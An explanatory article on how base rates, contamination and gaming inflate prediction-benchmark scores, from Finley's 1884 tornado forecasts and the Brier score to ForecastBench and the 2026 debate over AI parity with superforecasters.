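# Contamination, gaming and base rates in AI benchmarks that reward predicting what usually happens

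## What is a test that rewards predicting what usually happens?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which AI researchers use to compare systems and judge what they can do. In many benchmarks, the task is to predict something, such as whether an event will happen, how a person will answer a survey, or what happens in a cell after a researcher switches off a gene. Often one outcome is much more common than the others. A system can then score well by always giving the common answer, without knowing anything about the particular case, and its score will look like evidence of an ability it may not have. Meteorologists ran into the same problem in 1884 with a set of tornado forecasts simple enough to work through by hand.

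### Finley's tornado forecasts

John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States from March to May 1884. He used surface weather maps to mark each district as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. When he published his results that July, he treated the two labels as "tornado" and "no tornado" and reported the percentage of forecasts that came true. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled those results into a two-by-two table of forecasts and outcomes. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian government research page, has the same counts.

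| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right about 28 tornadoes and 2,680 cases of no tornado, which is 2,708 correct forecasts out of 2,803, or 96.6%. A forecaster who always wrote "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

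The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed this out in the same journal two months later, in a passage reprinted by Halbert (2021) in *Library Series*. Gilbert thought Finley was wrong to lump predictions of a rare event together with predictions of a frequent one as if both were equally hard. He wrote that anyone could match or beat Finley's figures "without any study of the meteorological record". Gilbert still thought the forecasts showed encouraging progress, and the table supports this. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, a comparison that the meteorologist Wladimir Köppen recommended at the time. Finley's warnings therefore carried information. The rule "always say no tornado" gets a higher percentage correct, even though it carries no information and would have missed all 51 tornadoes.

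### Base rates and routine predictions

The base rate of an outcome is how often it occurs in a group of similar cases. For Finley's tornadoes it was 51 in 2,803, or 1.8%. The group is called the reference class. Someone has to choose it, and different choices can give different base rates that are all correct. Murphy's monthly counts give a base rate of 1.5% for April and 2.5% for the eight-hour periods in May. Another contemporary, Hazen, stressed that tornadoes were much more likely on some 50 "special days" a year than on the rest, which suggests an even narrower class.

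A routine prediction is a prediction of what usually happens, with nothing specific to the case. The simplest kind comes from a constant predictor, a rule that gives the same answer to every item, such as the most common outcome or the average. Answering "no tornado" 2,803 times is an example. A no-change forecast, which meteorologists call persistence, instead predicts that the next value will equal the last one. For an exchange rate, it gives a new number every day, but it doesn't account for what will move the rate.

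Case-specific information is whatever distinguishes a case from the others in its reference class. For Finley, it was the pattern over a district on that morning's weather map. What counts as case-specific depends on the class chosen. Once somebody has tabulated how often tornadoes follow a given pressure pattern, a forecaster can look up the frequency instead of relying on insight into the day's weather.

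### Accuracy, the Brier score and skill

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, so Finley's was 2,708/2,803. It suits yes-or-no answers but ignores how confident the forecaster was in them. A common measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

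The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. It squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Suppose the chance of rain is 70%. The honest forecast has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while exaggerating to 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. If the rule used the plain gap instead, the honest forecast would score 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so that rule is not proper. The critics of the 1880s seem not to have considered how a scoring rule might change what forecasters say. Murphy finds the issue in a 1950 paper by G. W. Brier, after whom the score is named.

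A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe, even if they know little about the subject. Someone who knows only the base rate of tornadoes and forecasts 1.8% on all 2,803 occasions gets a Brier score of about 0.018, where lower is better. Forecasting 50% every time would give 0.25. The first score looks excellent, but getting it requires no knowledge of meteorology.

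This is why forecasters compare a score with that of a baseline, a simple predictor whose score is the point from which they judge others. Skill is improvement over a stated baseline. For scores where lower is better,

skill = 1 − (system's score / baseline's score).

A perfect system has a skill of 1, a system that equals the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. Finley made 72 + 23 = 95 errors, and the constant predictor would have made 51. His skill on error rate was therefore 1 − 95/51 = −0.86, although his accuracy was 96.6%.

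That verdict is too harsh, because it depends on reading "favourable" as "a tornado will come". The labels can instead be read as probabilities of a tornado, 28% for "favourable" and 0.9% for "unfavourable", which are the rates at which tornadoes turned out to follow them. The Brier score is then 0.01533, against 0.01786 for a constant forecast of 1.8%, and the skill is 1 − 0.01533/0.01786 = +0.14. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle reached the same figure in 1885 by a different method.

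Other critics got different scores from the same table. Gilbert used chance as his baseline. If 100 warnings were scattered at random, about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 would have hit tornadoes. He subtracted these chance hits from both Finley's 28 hits and the 123 occasions on which a tornado was forecast, seen or both, which gives 26.2/121.2 = 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught, 28/51, minus the share of quiet periods in which he raised a false alarm, 72/2,752, and got 0.52. The constant predictor scores zero under both measures, so both improve on percentage correct. But a skill score means little without its baseline and metric. Doolittle thought that averaging over such unlike predictions was worthless, and that correcting the average for chance only made its "worthlessness less apparent".

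Today forecasts are usually judged against chance, persistence and climatology (the long-run frequencies for a place and season). In 1889, H. H. Clayton justified the comparison with climatology by arguing that people ought to know the climate they live in, so a forecast becomes valuable only when it beats what they could get by stating "well known, or easily ascertained climatic facts". The matched baseline is based on the same idea. It gets the same cases, metric and routine information as the system under test, but no case-specific insight.

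Some modern benchmarks score models by how much they improve on a baseline. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, research teams submitted 160 models to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. On the organisers' metric, 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant no better than predicting the average in the training data. Even the best models improved little on that average, scoring 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*).

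### Routine reward, contamination and gaming

A system with little ability can get a high score for several reasons, and people often confuse them. An invented benchmark helps to distinguish them. Its makers want to measure business judgement, so they describe 1,000 small shops and ask the system whether each one will close within a year. Of the 1,000 shops, 60 close within the year.

One system answers "stays open" every time and is right in 94% of cases. It scores well without any leak or rule-breaking because the test rewards predicting the usual outcome.

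Now suppose the shops date from 2024 and a second system was trained on text that included local newspapers from 2025. It identifies 55 of the 60 closures because its training text included reports of them. This is contamination, which means that the tested system has access to the answers, or traces of them, before or during the test. The example is also a backtest, a test on past events in which the system should have only the information that was available beforehand. Contamination by information from after the forecast date is called temporal leakage.

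In a third case, the scoring program skips any answer it cannot parse and averages the rest. A developer tries forty versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest score. That version happens to produce garbled text only for the shops whose accounts are hard to interpret, so skipping those answers raises its score without any improvement in its judgement. This is gaming, which means raising a score in ways that do not improve the ability the benchmark should measure. It is still gaming if the developer did not intend it or notice it.

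In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish leaks from manipulation of the scorer by where the interference acts. A leak adds to the system's knowledge of the answer, whereas manipulation changes how the scorer treats an answer the system has already chosen. (Gaming in the broad sense also covers steps taken before scoring, such as choosing which version to submit.) The system that always answers "stays open" involves neither, because it knows nothing about any particular shop's fate and the scorer works as its makers intended. Angulo and colleagues add that prior access counts as contamination only relative to the ability being tested. The second system would have earned its marks on a test of memory for local news.

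Testing on new shops, whose fate nobody yet knows, would stop the second system but not the first, since most of next year's shops will stay open too. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify expecting a benchmark score to hold on new cases of the same kind: the test data are independent of the model, they are a random sample from one population, and there are enough of them. Contamination violates the first condition, but a test of a constant predictor can meet all three.

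### Measuring nothing specific

Anyone can check the first system's 94%, and it would score about the same on another 1,000 such shops. But the score lacks construct validity, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define in *Measuring what Matters* as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically covering too little of its target. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise treats reliable benchmarks as useful only as a means to reliable estimates of capability.

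Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the reasoning from a score to a claim into a series of inferences, each with its own conditions. The first goes from the score to expected performance on more cases of the same kind, the next to performance on other benchmarks, and a later one to the task in general, such as forecasting tornadoes. That last inference requires, among other things, a metric that reflects success at the task. Percentage correct on Finley's table supports the first inference well enough but not the last, because a rule that never forecasts a tornado scores higher than Finley did.

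Even where no constant predictor would do well on a current AI benchmark, the scores may reflect something other than what the benchmark is meant to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests with the same label ranked the models in the same order. One test, BBQ, is meant to detect social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong; the correct answer is that the text does not settle it. A biased model might say John, but so might one that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Tests labelled "reasoning" and "knowledge" ranked the models so similarly that the two labels could hardly be told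 apart.

Poor repeatability does not seem to be the explanation. After setting aside four benchmarks that were sensitive to answer format, Desai and colleagues found that the rankings of shared models agreed well, with a mean correlation of 0.74, on ten that also appear in HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The BBQ result still calls for caution for two reasons. Bias may be several things, in which case weak agreement among bias tests is not a defect. The analysis also did not remove the general ability that may raise a strong model's score on almost everything. A good score on BBQ, unlike one on Finley's percentage, does require an ability, though perhaps not the one its label names. Both measures allow a second route to a high score, and the score alone does not show which route a system took.

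Benchmark makers often leave open what their tests measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They recommend, among other things, separately testing how well systems do on subtasks that a benchmark involves but isn't meant to measure. On a prediction benchmark, one such subtask is knowing what usually happens.

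## Why does a forecaster who knows nothing about the case score well?

A forecaster's gain from knowing what usually happens depends on the scoring rule and on how common the outcome is. For the Brier score, simple algebra gives the exact gain.

### The expected score for stating the base rate

Suppose a forecaster gives every question the same probability b, and b is the true base rate. A share b of the questions resolve "yes", and each of these scores (1 − b)². The remaining share, 1 − b, resolve "no", and each scores b². The expected Brier score is

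b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b)[(1 − b) + b] = b(1 − b).

| Base rate b | Expected Brier score for always stating b | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 99% |

The formula b(1 − b) accounts for the 0.018 that a constant forecast of 1.8% scored on Finley's tornadoes. Very common events give the same low scores as very rare ones, because b(1 − b) is the same for 0.9 as for 0.1. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) describes a model that forecasts whether a word will turn up at least once in a given community in a given year. The word turns up in 90.2% of cases, so a constant forecast of 0.902 already has a Brier score of 0.088. The model's score of 0.067 looks close to perfect, but its skill over that baseline is only about 0.24.

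A more general formula separates the difficulty of a question from the forecaster's error. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², a rearrangement of a result in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025). Overstating a probability by ten percentage points adds only 0.01. Moving from events with a 10% chance to events with a 20% chance adds 0.07, even if the forecaster always states the true chance. Hoessly simulated both effects with risks estimated from a US health survey, in which 7% of the sample had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. A model that overstated every patient's risk of osteoporosis by ten points got a median score of 0.064, while a model that gave the true probability of smoking for each patient got 0.168.

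Squaring also penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. For an event with a 10% chance, a forecaster who says it will never happen has an expected score of 0.1, while one who says 25% has a worse expected score of 0.1125. Many people would prefer the second forecast if the event were dangerous.

### Ninety rare questions and ten even ones

Most benchmarks mix questions with different base rates. Take a set of 100 questions, of which 90 have a 2% chance of "yes" and 10 have a 50% chance. The 90 might ask whether a particular government will fall this month, and the 10 whether a particular close vote will pass. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart, but knows nothing about any individual government or vote, states 2% for the former and 50% for the latter. The expected score is

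0.9 × (0.02 × 0.98) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0426.

Against three different baselines, the forecaster's skill is as follows.

| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Skill of the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Always say 50% | 0.25 | 83% |
| Always state the pooled rate, 6.8% | 0.0634 | 33% |
| State each group's own rate | 0.0426 | 0% |

The 83% improvement would mislead few people, since answering 50% to every question is an obviously weak baseline. The 33% improvement over the pooled rate is easier to mistake for insight, because the pooled rate is a real base rate and *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes its Brier score as "the score to beat". The forecaster here beats that score by a third just by recognising what kind of question each one is.

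A forecaster's skill may be low because the forecaster knew little or because there was little to know. If every question in the example really has a 2% or a 50% chance, zero is the best skill anyone can expect against the group rates. Hoessly gives this as a reason not to dismiss a model whose score is close to b(1 − b). In the osteoporosis simulation, even perfect knowledge of every patient's risk improved on the constant forecast by a median of only 0.011, a skill of about 0.17. With samples of 300 patients and true risks spread evenly between 0 and 20%, the perfect model scored worse than the constant forecast in 6% of runs.

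### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 Allan Murphy, later the historian of the Finley affair, published a way to split the Brier score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. First sort the N forecasts by the probability stated. Suppose the forecaster stated the probability Pₖ on nₖ occasions, the event followed on oₖ of them, and the event's overall rate was ō. Then

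Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ/nₖ − Pₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ/nₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Uncertainty is b(1 − b) calculated over the whole set. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers them.

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so lower is better, despite the name. If it rains after half of the 30% forecasts, the penalty for those forecasts is (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. A forecaster whose probabilities match the observed frequencies is well calibrated and has a reliability of zero.

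Resolution measures how much the outcome rates differ between the forecaster's groups. Lower scores are better, and higher resolution lowers the score. A constant forecast puts all the questions in one group, so it has no resolution. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can repair reliability afterwards but not resolution. If rain follows half of the 30% forecasts, a forecaster can relabel them as 50%, but this does not help tell the wet days from the dry ones.

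It is therefore tempting to read resolution as a measure of insight. In the example of the 100 questions, reliability is zero because the forecaster states the correct rates. The other terms are

- uncertainty = 0.068 × 0.932 = 0.06338
- resolution = 0.9 × (0.02 − 0.068)² + 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.068)² = 0.02074

and 0 − 0.02074 + 0.06338 = 0.04264, the score found earlier. The forecaster appears to have resolved a third of the uncertainty. But if we decompose the score separately for the 90 rare questions and the 10 even ones, the resolution is zero in both, because the forecaster gives the same answer throughout each group.

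*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives resolution from the law of total variance. The total variance of the outcomes (0.06338) is the variance within groups (0.04264) plus the variance between them (0.02074). The forecaster accounts for all of the variance between groups but none of the variance within them.

Siegert also showed that resolution equals the score of a reference forecast minus the score of the tested forecast after recalibration. Murphy's reference is the pooled rate. If the group rates are the reference instead, resolution in the example falls to 0.04264 − 0.04264 = 0. Siegert tried a similar change on real forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a related score measured in degrees. Resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 when the reference changed from the long-run distribution of temperatures to a forecast based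 on the previous summer's temperature, although the tested forecasts stayed the same.

The decomposition can also show that a forecaster's Brier score improved while its discrimination got worse. Li, Li and Cong (2026) applied it in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* to forecasts by Opus, a language model from Anthropic, on yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The Brier score was 0.207 on questions resolved by the end of 2024, whose answers the model could have seen in training, and 0.193 on questions resolved from the end of June 2025. But resolution, which measures discrimination, was lower on the newer questions (0.034 against 0.048). The Brier score was better on these questions because their outcomes were less uncertain (0.215 against 0.233) and the model was better calibrated (0.012 against 0.023). The 95% intervals for the two resolution figures overlap slightly,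 so chance may explain some of the drop. Murphy's uncertainty term here uses one pooled rate for questions from nine domains, including sport, politics and weather, so some of the remaining resolution may come from telling kinds of question apart.

### Pooling places with different climates

Weather services often pool forecasts from many places, which can create apparent skill in the same way. Hamill and Juras (*Measuring forecast skill*, 2006) became interested in this after Hamill's own evaluation had shown high skill in wind forecasts five days ahead, which did not fit experience.

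They imagined a planet with two small islands on which nobody can forecast the weather. Each day's maximum temperature is a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +α on one island and −α on the other. The forecasts are separate random draws from the same island's curve, so they contain no information about that day's weather. The event to predict is a maximum temperature above zero.

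True skill is zero whatever the value of α. But when Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each island and pooled the results, all three standard measures they tried showed positive skill, and it grew as the islands' climates moved apart. When α = 1, the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. A forecaster who states those rates gets a Brier score of 0.13, while one who always states the pooled rate of 50% gets 0.25, so the apparent skill is 0.47. When the climates are very different, almost any forecast that reflects them looks nearly perfect, which makes good forecasts hard to distinguish from mediocre ones. When Hamill and Juras calculated skill separately for each island and averaged the two values, the result was zero within sampling error.

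Pooling also changes how much each place counts. In a second simulation, the event was a temperature above 2. The forecasts for one island were worthless, while those for the other had a correlation of 0.9 with the observed temperature. Hamill and Juras then increased the spread of temperatures on the second island, which made the event more common there (26% of days instead of 3%) but left the correlation unchanged. The equitable threat score, which uses the same formula as Gilbert's correction for chance in Finley's table, rose from 0.42 to 0.53 for the second island alone. It rose from 0.19 to 0.50 for the two islands pooled, because the second island now supplied over 98% of the hits.

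Real rainfall forecasts showed a similar gap. For days with more than 5 mm of rain across the contiguous United States, in January and February from 1979 to 2003, the pooled threat score was about 0.415. When Hamill and Juras sorted the locations into six classes by how often such rain fell, the weighted average of the classes' scores was about 0.28. False skill explains only some of the difference, because pooling also gave more weight to the wet south-east and the west coast, where the forecasts scored higher. Hamill and Juras advise researchers to check, before using any measure, that a forecast of the local climate gets the expected score of zero.

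### Rare events and the papal conclave

A mixture of base rates also affects which abilities a benchmark rewards. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who gives the correct base rate for every question gets an average Brier score, where lower is better, of (0.25 + 0.0475)/2 = 0.149. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the 50% questions scores 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 does better, with an average of 0.099.

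The second forecaster's improvement would take some skill, such as sorting the coin-flips into one half that come true 82% of the time and another half that come true 18% of the time. That is still far from perfect foresight, but it improves the average twice as much. The imbalance is greater in the set of 90 rare questions and 10 even ones. Perfect foresight lowers the score by 0.018 on the 90 rare questions and by 0.025 on the 10 even ones. A developer who wants a better average therefore has little reason to go beyond the base rate on rare events, even if those are the ones users most need to know about.

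A forecaster who knows nothing about the case can look better calibrated than one who knows more. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in 100 is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster is more useful but looks worse calibrated, because one of the five front-runners wins, which is 20% rather than the stated 10%, and none of the other 95 do.

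In Murphy's terms, calibration measures reliability but leaves out resolution. The uniform forecast has zero reliability error and zero resolution, and scores 0.0099. The informed forecast has a reliability error of 0.0005 but a resolution of 0.0019, and scores 0.0085. Lower is better, so the full Brier score ranks the informed forecast first, by only 0.0014. One conclave is also too small a sample to judge calibration. If the pope came from the five front-runners in half of all conclaves, giving each of them a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated in the long run.

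### Accuracy, correlation and F1

Accuracy hides most of these differences. On the 100 questions, someone who always answers "no" is right 93.2% of the time on average. So is someone who answers "yes" to the 10 even questions and "no" to the rest, because either answer to an even question is right half the time. Accuracy also ignores confidence, so a forecaster with good evidence for raising the probability of a rare event from 2% to 40% gains nothing by doing so. Paleka and colleagues would use accuracy only as a sanity check on binary questions.

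Correlation has the opposite weakness, because it can be high for a forecaster who only tells groups apart. In the example of the 100 questions, the correlation between the group rates and the outcomes is 0.57 because both are higher on average among the even questions. Seasons raise the correlation for temperature forecasts in the same way, since anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, ECMWF (2015), warns that direct correlations can be misleadingly high for this reason. Its standard practice is still to subtract the climate average from both forecast and observation and correlate what remains. Even then, a forecast with a correlation of 50% has an error no smaller than a forecast of the climate average. Subtracting the group rates in the example makes every forecast zero, which leaves nothing to correlate.

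For tasks that sort items into classes, researchers often use F1 instead of accuracy. Precision is the share of a system's predictions of a class that are correct, recall is the share of that class's real cases that the system finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A constant predictor can also score well on F1. Someone who answers "no" to all 100 questions has an F1 of 0.96 on the class "no". Macro-averaged F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, so rare classes count as much as common ones. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), a test of language models on sorting software requirements, uses macro-averaged F1 because accuracy and size-weighted F1 can hide poor results on small classes.

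| Measure | Always "no" | "Yes" to the 10 even questions, "no" to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Macro-averaged recall | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Macro-averaging removes most of the constant predictor's advantage. The predictor's F1 on "yes" is zero, so its macro F1 falls to 0.48. But macro F1 still depends on the base rate, so a predictor that always answered "yes" would get only 0.06. *Findings of the 2016 WMT Shared Task on Cross-lingual Pronoun Prediction* (2019) describes a switch from macro F1 to macro-averaged recall, on which any constant predictor gets 1 divided by the number of classes. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) found two formulas in use under the name macro F1, one of which can give misleadingly high scores to classifiers that heavily favour some classes. It recommends the other, the average of the classes' F1 scores, which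 is used here.

Neither macro-averaged measure solves the problem of mixed groups. Answering "yes" to the 10 even questions and "no" to the other 90 raises both scores greatly, although the answers use nothing specific to any question. Within either group, those answers have a macro-averaged recall of 0.50, the same as any constant predictor.

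## How much do language models' forecasting scores owe to base rates and market prices?

ForecastBench tests how well people and language models predict future events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Its results are among the main evidence that AI now forecasts as well as the best humans. A system can earn a lot of credit on it with routine predictions, because half the questions come from templates, some with extreme base rates, and the other half come with a market price that the system can submit as its forecast.

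The institute publishes 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Since they are all about the future, no training data can contain the answers. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger therefore treat accurate forecasts as a sign of "genuine capability, rather than data leakage or memorization" in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Asking about the future rules out memorisation but not predicting what usually happens, as with testing on new shops in the earlier example.

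### Dataset questions and their templates

A program generates each round's 250 dataset questions by filling in templates with data from ACLED (which records riots and armed conflict), the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, Yahoo Finance, and Wikipedia. One question from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record for the 400-metre individual medley a month later. Another was whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their average over the past year. The prompt includes the current value, such as the record holder's name. Forecasters give probabilities for up to eight dates, from one week to ten years ahead, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026).

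In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Murphy calculated how often each type of dataset question resolves "yes". The last column of the table gives b(1 − b) for some of these rates, where b is the rate.

| Question type | Share resolving "yes" | Expected Brier score for stating that share |
|---|---|---|
| A vaccine for a given disease will exist by the date | 0.00 | 0.000 |
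| Conflict events will rise tenfold | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| A chess player's rating will rise by at least 1% | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| A swimmer will still hold a world record | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| Conflict events will increase at all | 0.23 | 0.177 |
| An economic series from FRED will rise | 0.42 | 0.244 |
| A share price from Yahoo Finance will rise | 0.58 | 0.244 |

A forecaster who knows nothing about medicine or swimming can use base rates to get an almost perfect score on the first four types. For share prices and economic series, the base rate is close to 50% and hardly helps.

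ForecastBench reports its results on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score).

Higher is better on this scale. Perfect foresight scores 100, always saying 50% scores 50, and being certain and wrong every time scores 0.

Kevin Murphy tested several forecasting systems on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, half of them dataset questions. On the dataset questions, forecasting the base rate for each question type scored 58.3. Murphy's own system, a language model that searches the web and keeps a running summary of the evidence, scored 62.7. These scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.174 and 0.139, so the system's skill over the base rates was 0.20. xAI's Grok 4.20 beat the base rates by 4.7 points on the half of the questions it had answered. Of the other two systems, an entry from the forecasting company Cassi AI scored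 1.3 points above the base rates and Foresight-32B scored 2.3 points below them, and chance could explain both gaps. This was a backtest, and a second model flagged information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the search results that Murphy's system kept.

Case-specific information can also make a forecast worse. Murphy describes a question from another tournament, on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five attempts, the system first reasoned that renaming efforts usually fail and put the chance at 5%. It raised this to 65% after finding that President Trump had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it, then settled on 28% because the site seemed to use static map images that would need redrawing. The five attempts averaged 57%. The name did not appear in time, so the early guess of 5% would have had a Brier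 score of 0.0025, against 0.078 for the final 28% and 0.325 for the average. One question proves little, but here the system's base-rate estimate was more accurate than the forecasts it made after searching.

### The market price in the prompt

The other 250 questions in each round are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The institute takes them from the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold and the forecasting platforms Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Each site provides a running estimate of the probability, based on either traders' bets or users' combined forecasts. ForecastBench treats both as the market price.

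Unlike a base rate, a market price can contain a great deal of information about the specific case. Traders gathered that information, so a system that submits the price gets credit for their work.

ForecastBench has two main leaderboards. On the Baseline leaderboard, models answer without tools or the market price. On the Tournament leaderboard, developers can add web search, further training or combinations of models, and the prompt includes the market price. That price dates from the day the institute compiled the questions, about ten days before the forecasts are due.

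In autumn 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that several models were copying the market price. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led all other models on market questions at the time, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues called this copying a shortcut that reveals little about a model's abilities, and they recommended the Baseline leaderboard for judging models on market questions.

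Seeing the market price still helped simple systems a lot. In an April 2026 leaderboard snapshot that Murphy reproduces, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.8 overall with the price in its prompt but no search or other tools. Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines several models, scored 67.9.

### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

Forecasters join ForecastBench at different times and answer different questions, so their raw scores are not comparable. In Murphy's backtest, differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores. ForecastBench therefore uses an adjusted score:

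adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. If the price is 80% and the event does not happen, the price has a squared error of 0.64. A forecaster who said 70% has a squared error of 0.49, beating the market by 0.15. Anyone who submits the due-date price gets an adjusted score equal to the average difficulty, whatever the questions, so the adjusted market score compares a forecaster with the price.

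Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did. A correct answer about a swimming record then earns less credit than one about a share price. But this difficulty adjustment is the same for everyone who answers a given question, so it cancels out when comparing two forecasters who answered the same set. It does not show whether either beat the base rate.

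### The parity claim of July 2026

The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters on this benchmark comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The institute tested whether the leading systems' accuracy differed from that of the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the two sides were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction 41% of the time. The data are compatible with parity but also with a modest gap, because failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none.

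Cassi's system also became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute considered market questions in some ways the better test of human-like skill. It wrote that models may have an advantage on dataset questions because these involve looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates, whereas market questions often require judgement about one-off events.

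The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting and so has a commercial interest in the answer, replied the same month. Several of its objections rest on facts about the design that the institute acknowledges. *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts came from a single occasion in July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in, and the company cites trial evidence that teams do better than individuals.

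Good Judgment also disputed the distinction between the two kinds of question. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases supply base rates for both, so a lead on market questions does not necessarily indicate better judgement about novel events. The company also objected that the July post did not mention GPT-4.5's copying or examine whether the new leaders did the same.

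Good Judgment cited a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system only matched the market, and its written explanations referred to market-based trackers. Good Judgment said superforecasters had consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market put it in the low 90s. If the market stood at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score for that decision was only 0.08² = 0.0064 better than the market's.

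Good Judgment has since published a larger comparison of its own. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average Brier scores across 16 races of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat wins the still undecided race in Alaska. Most of the gap comes from Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, where the superforecasters gave the winning Democrats higher chances than Polymarket did. The result is therefore closer to one successful judgement about the Democrats' strength than to 16 separate successes.

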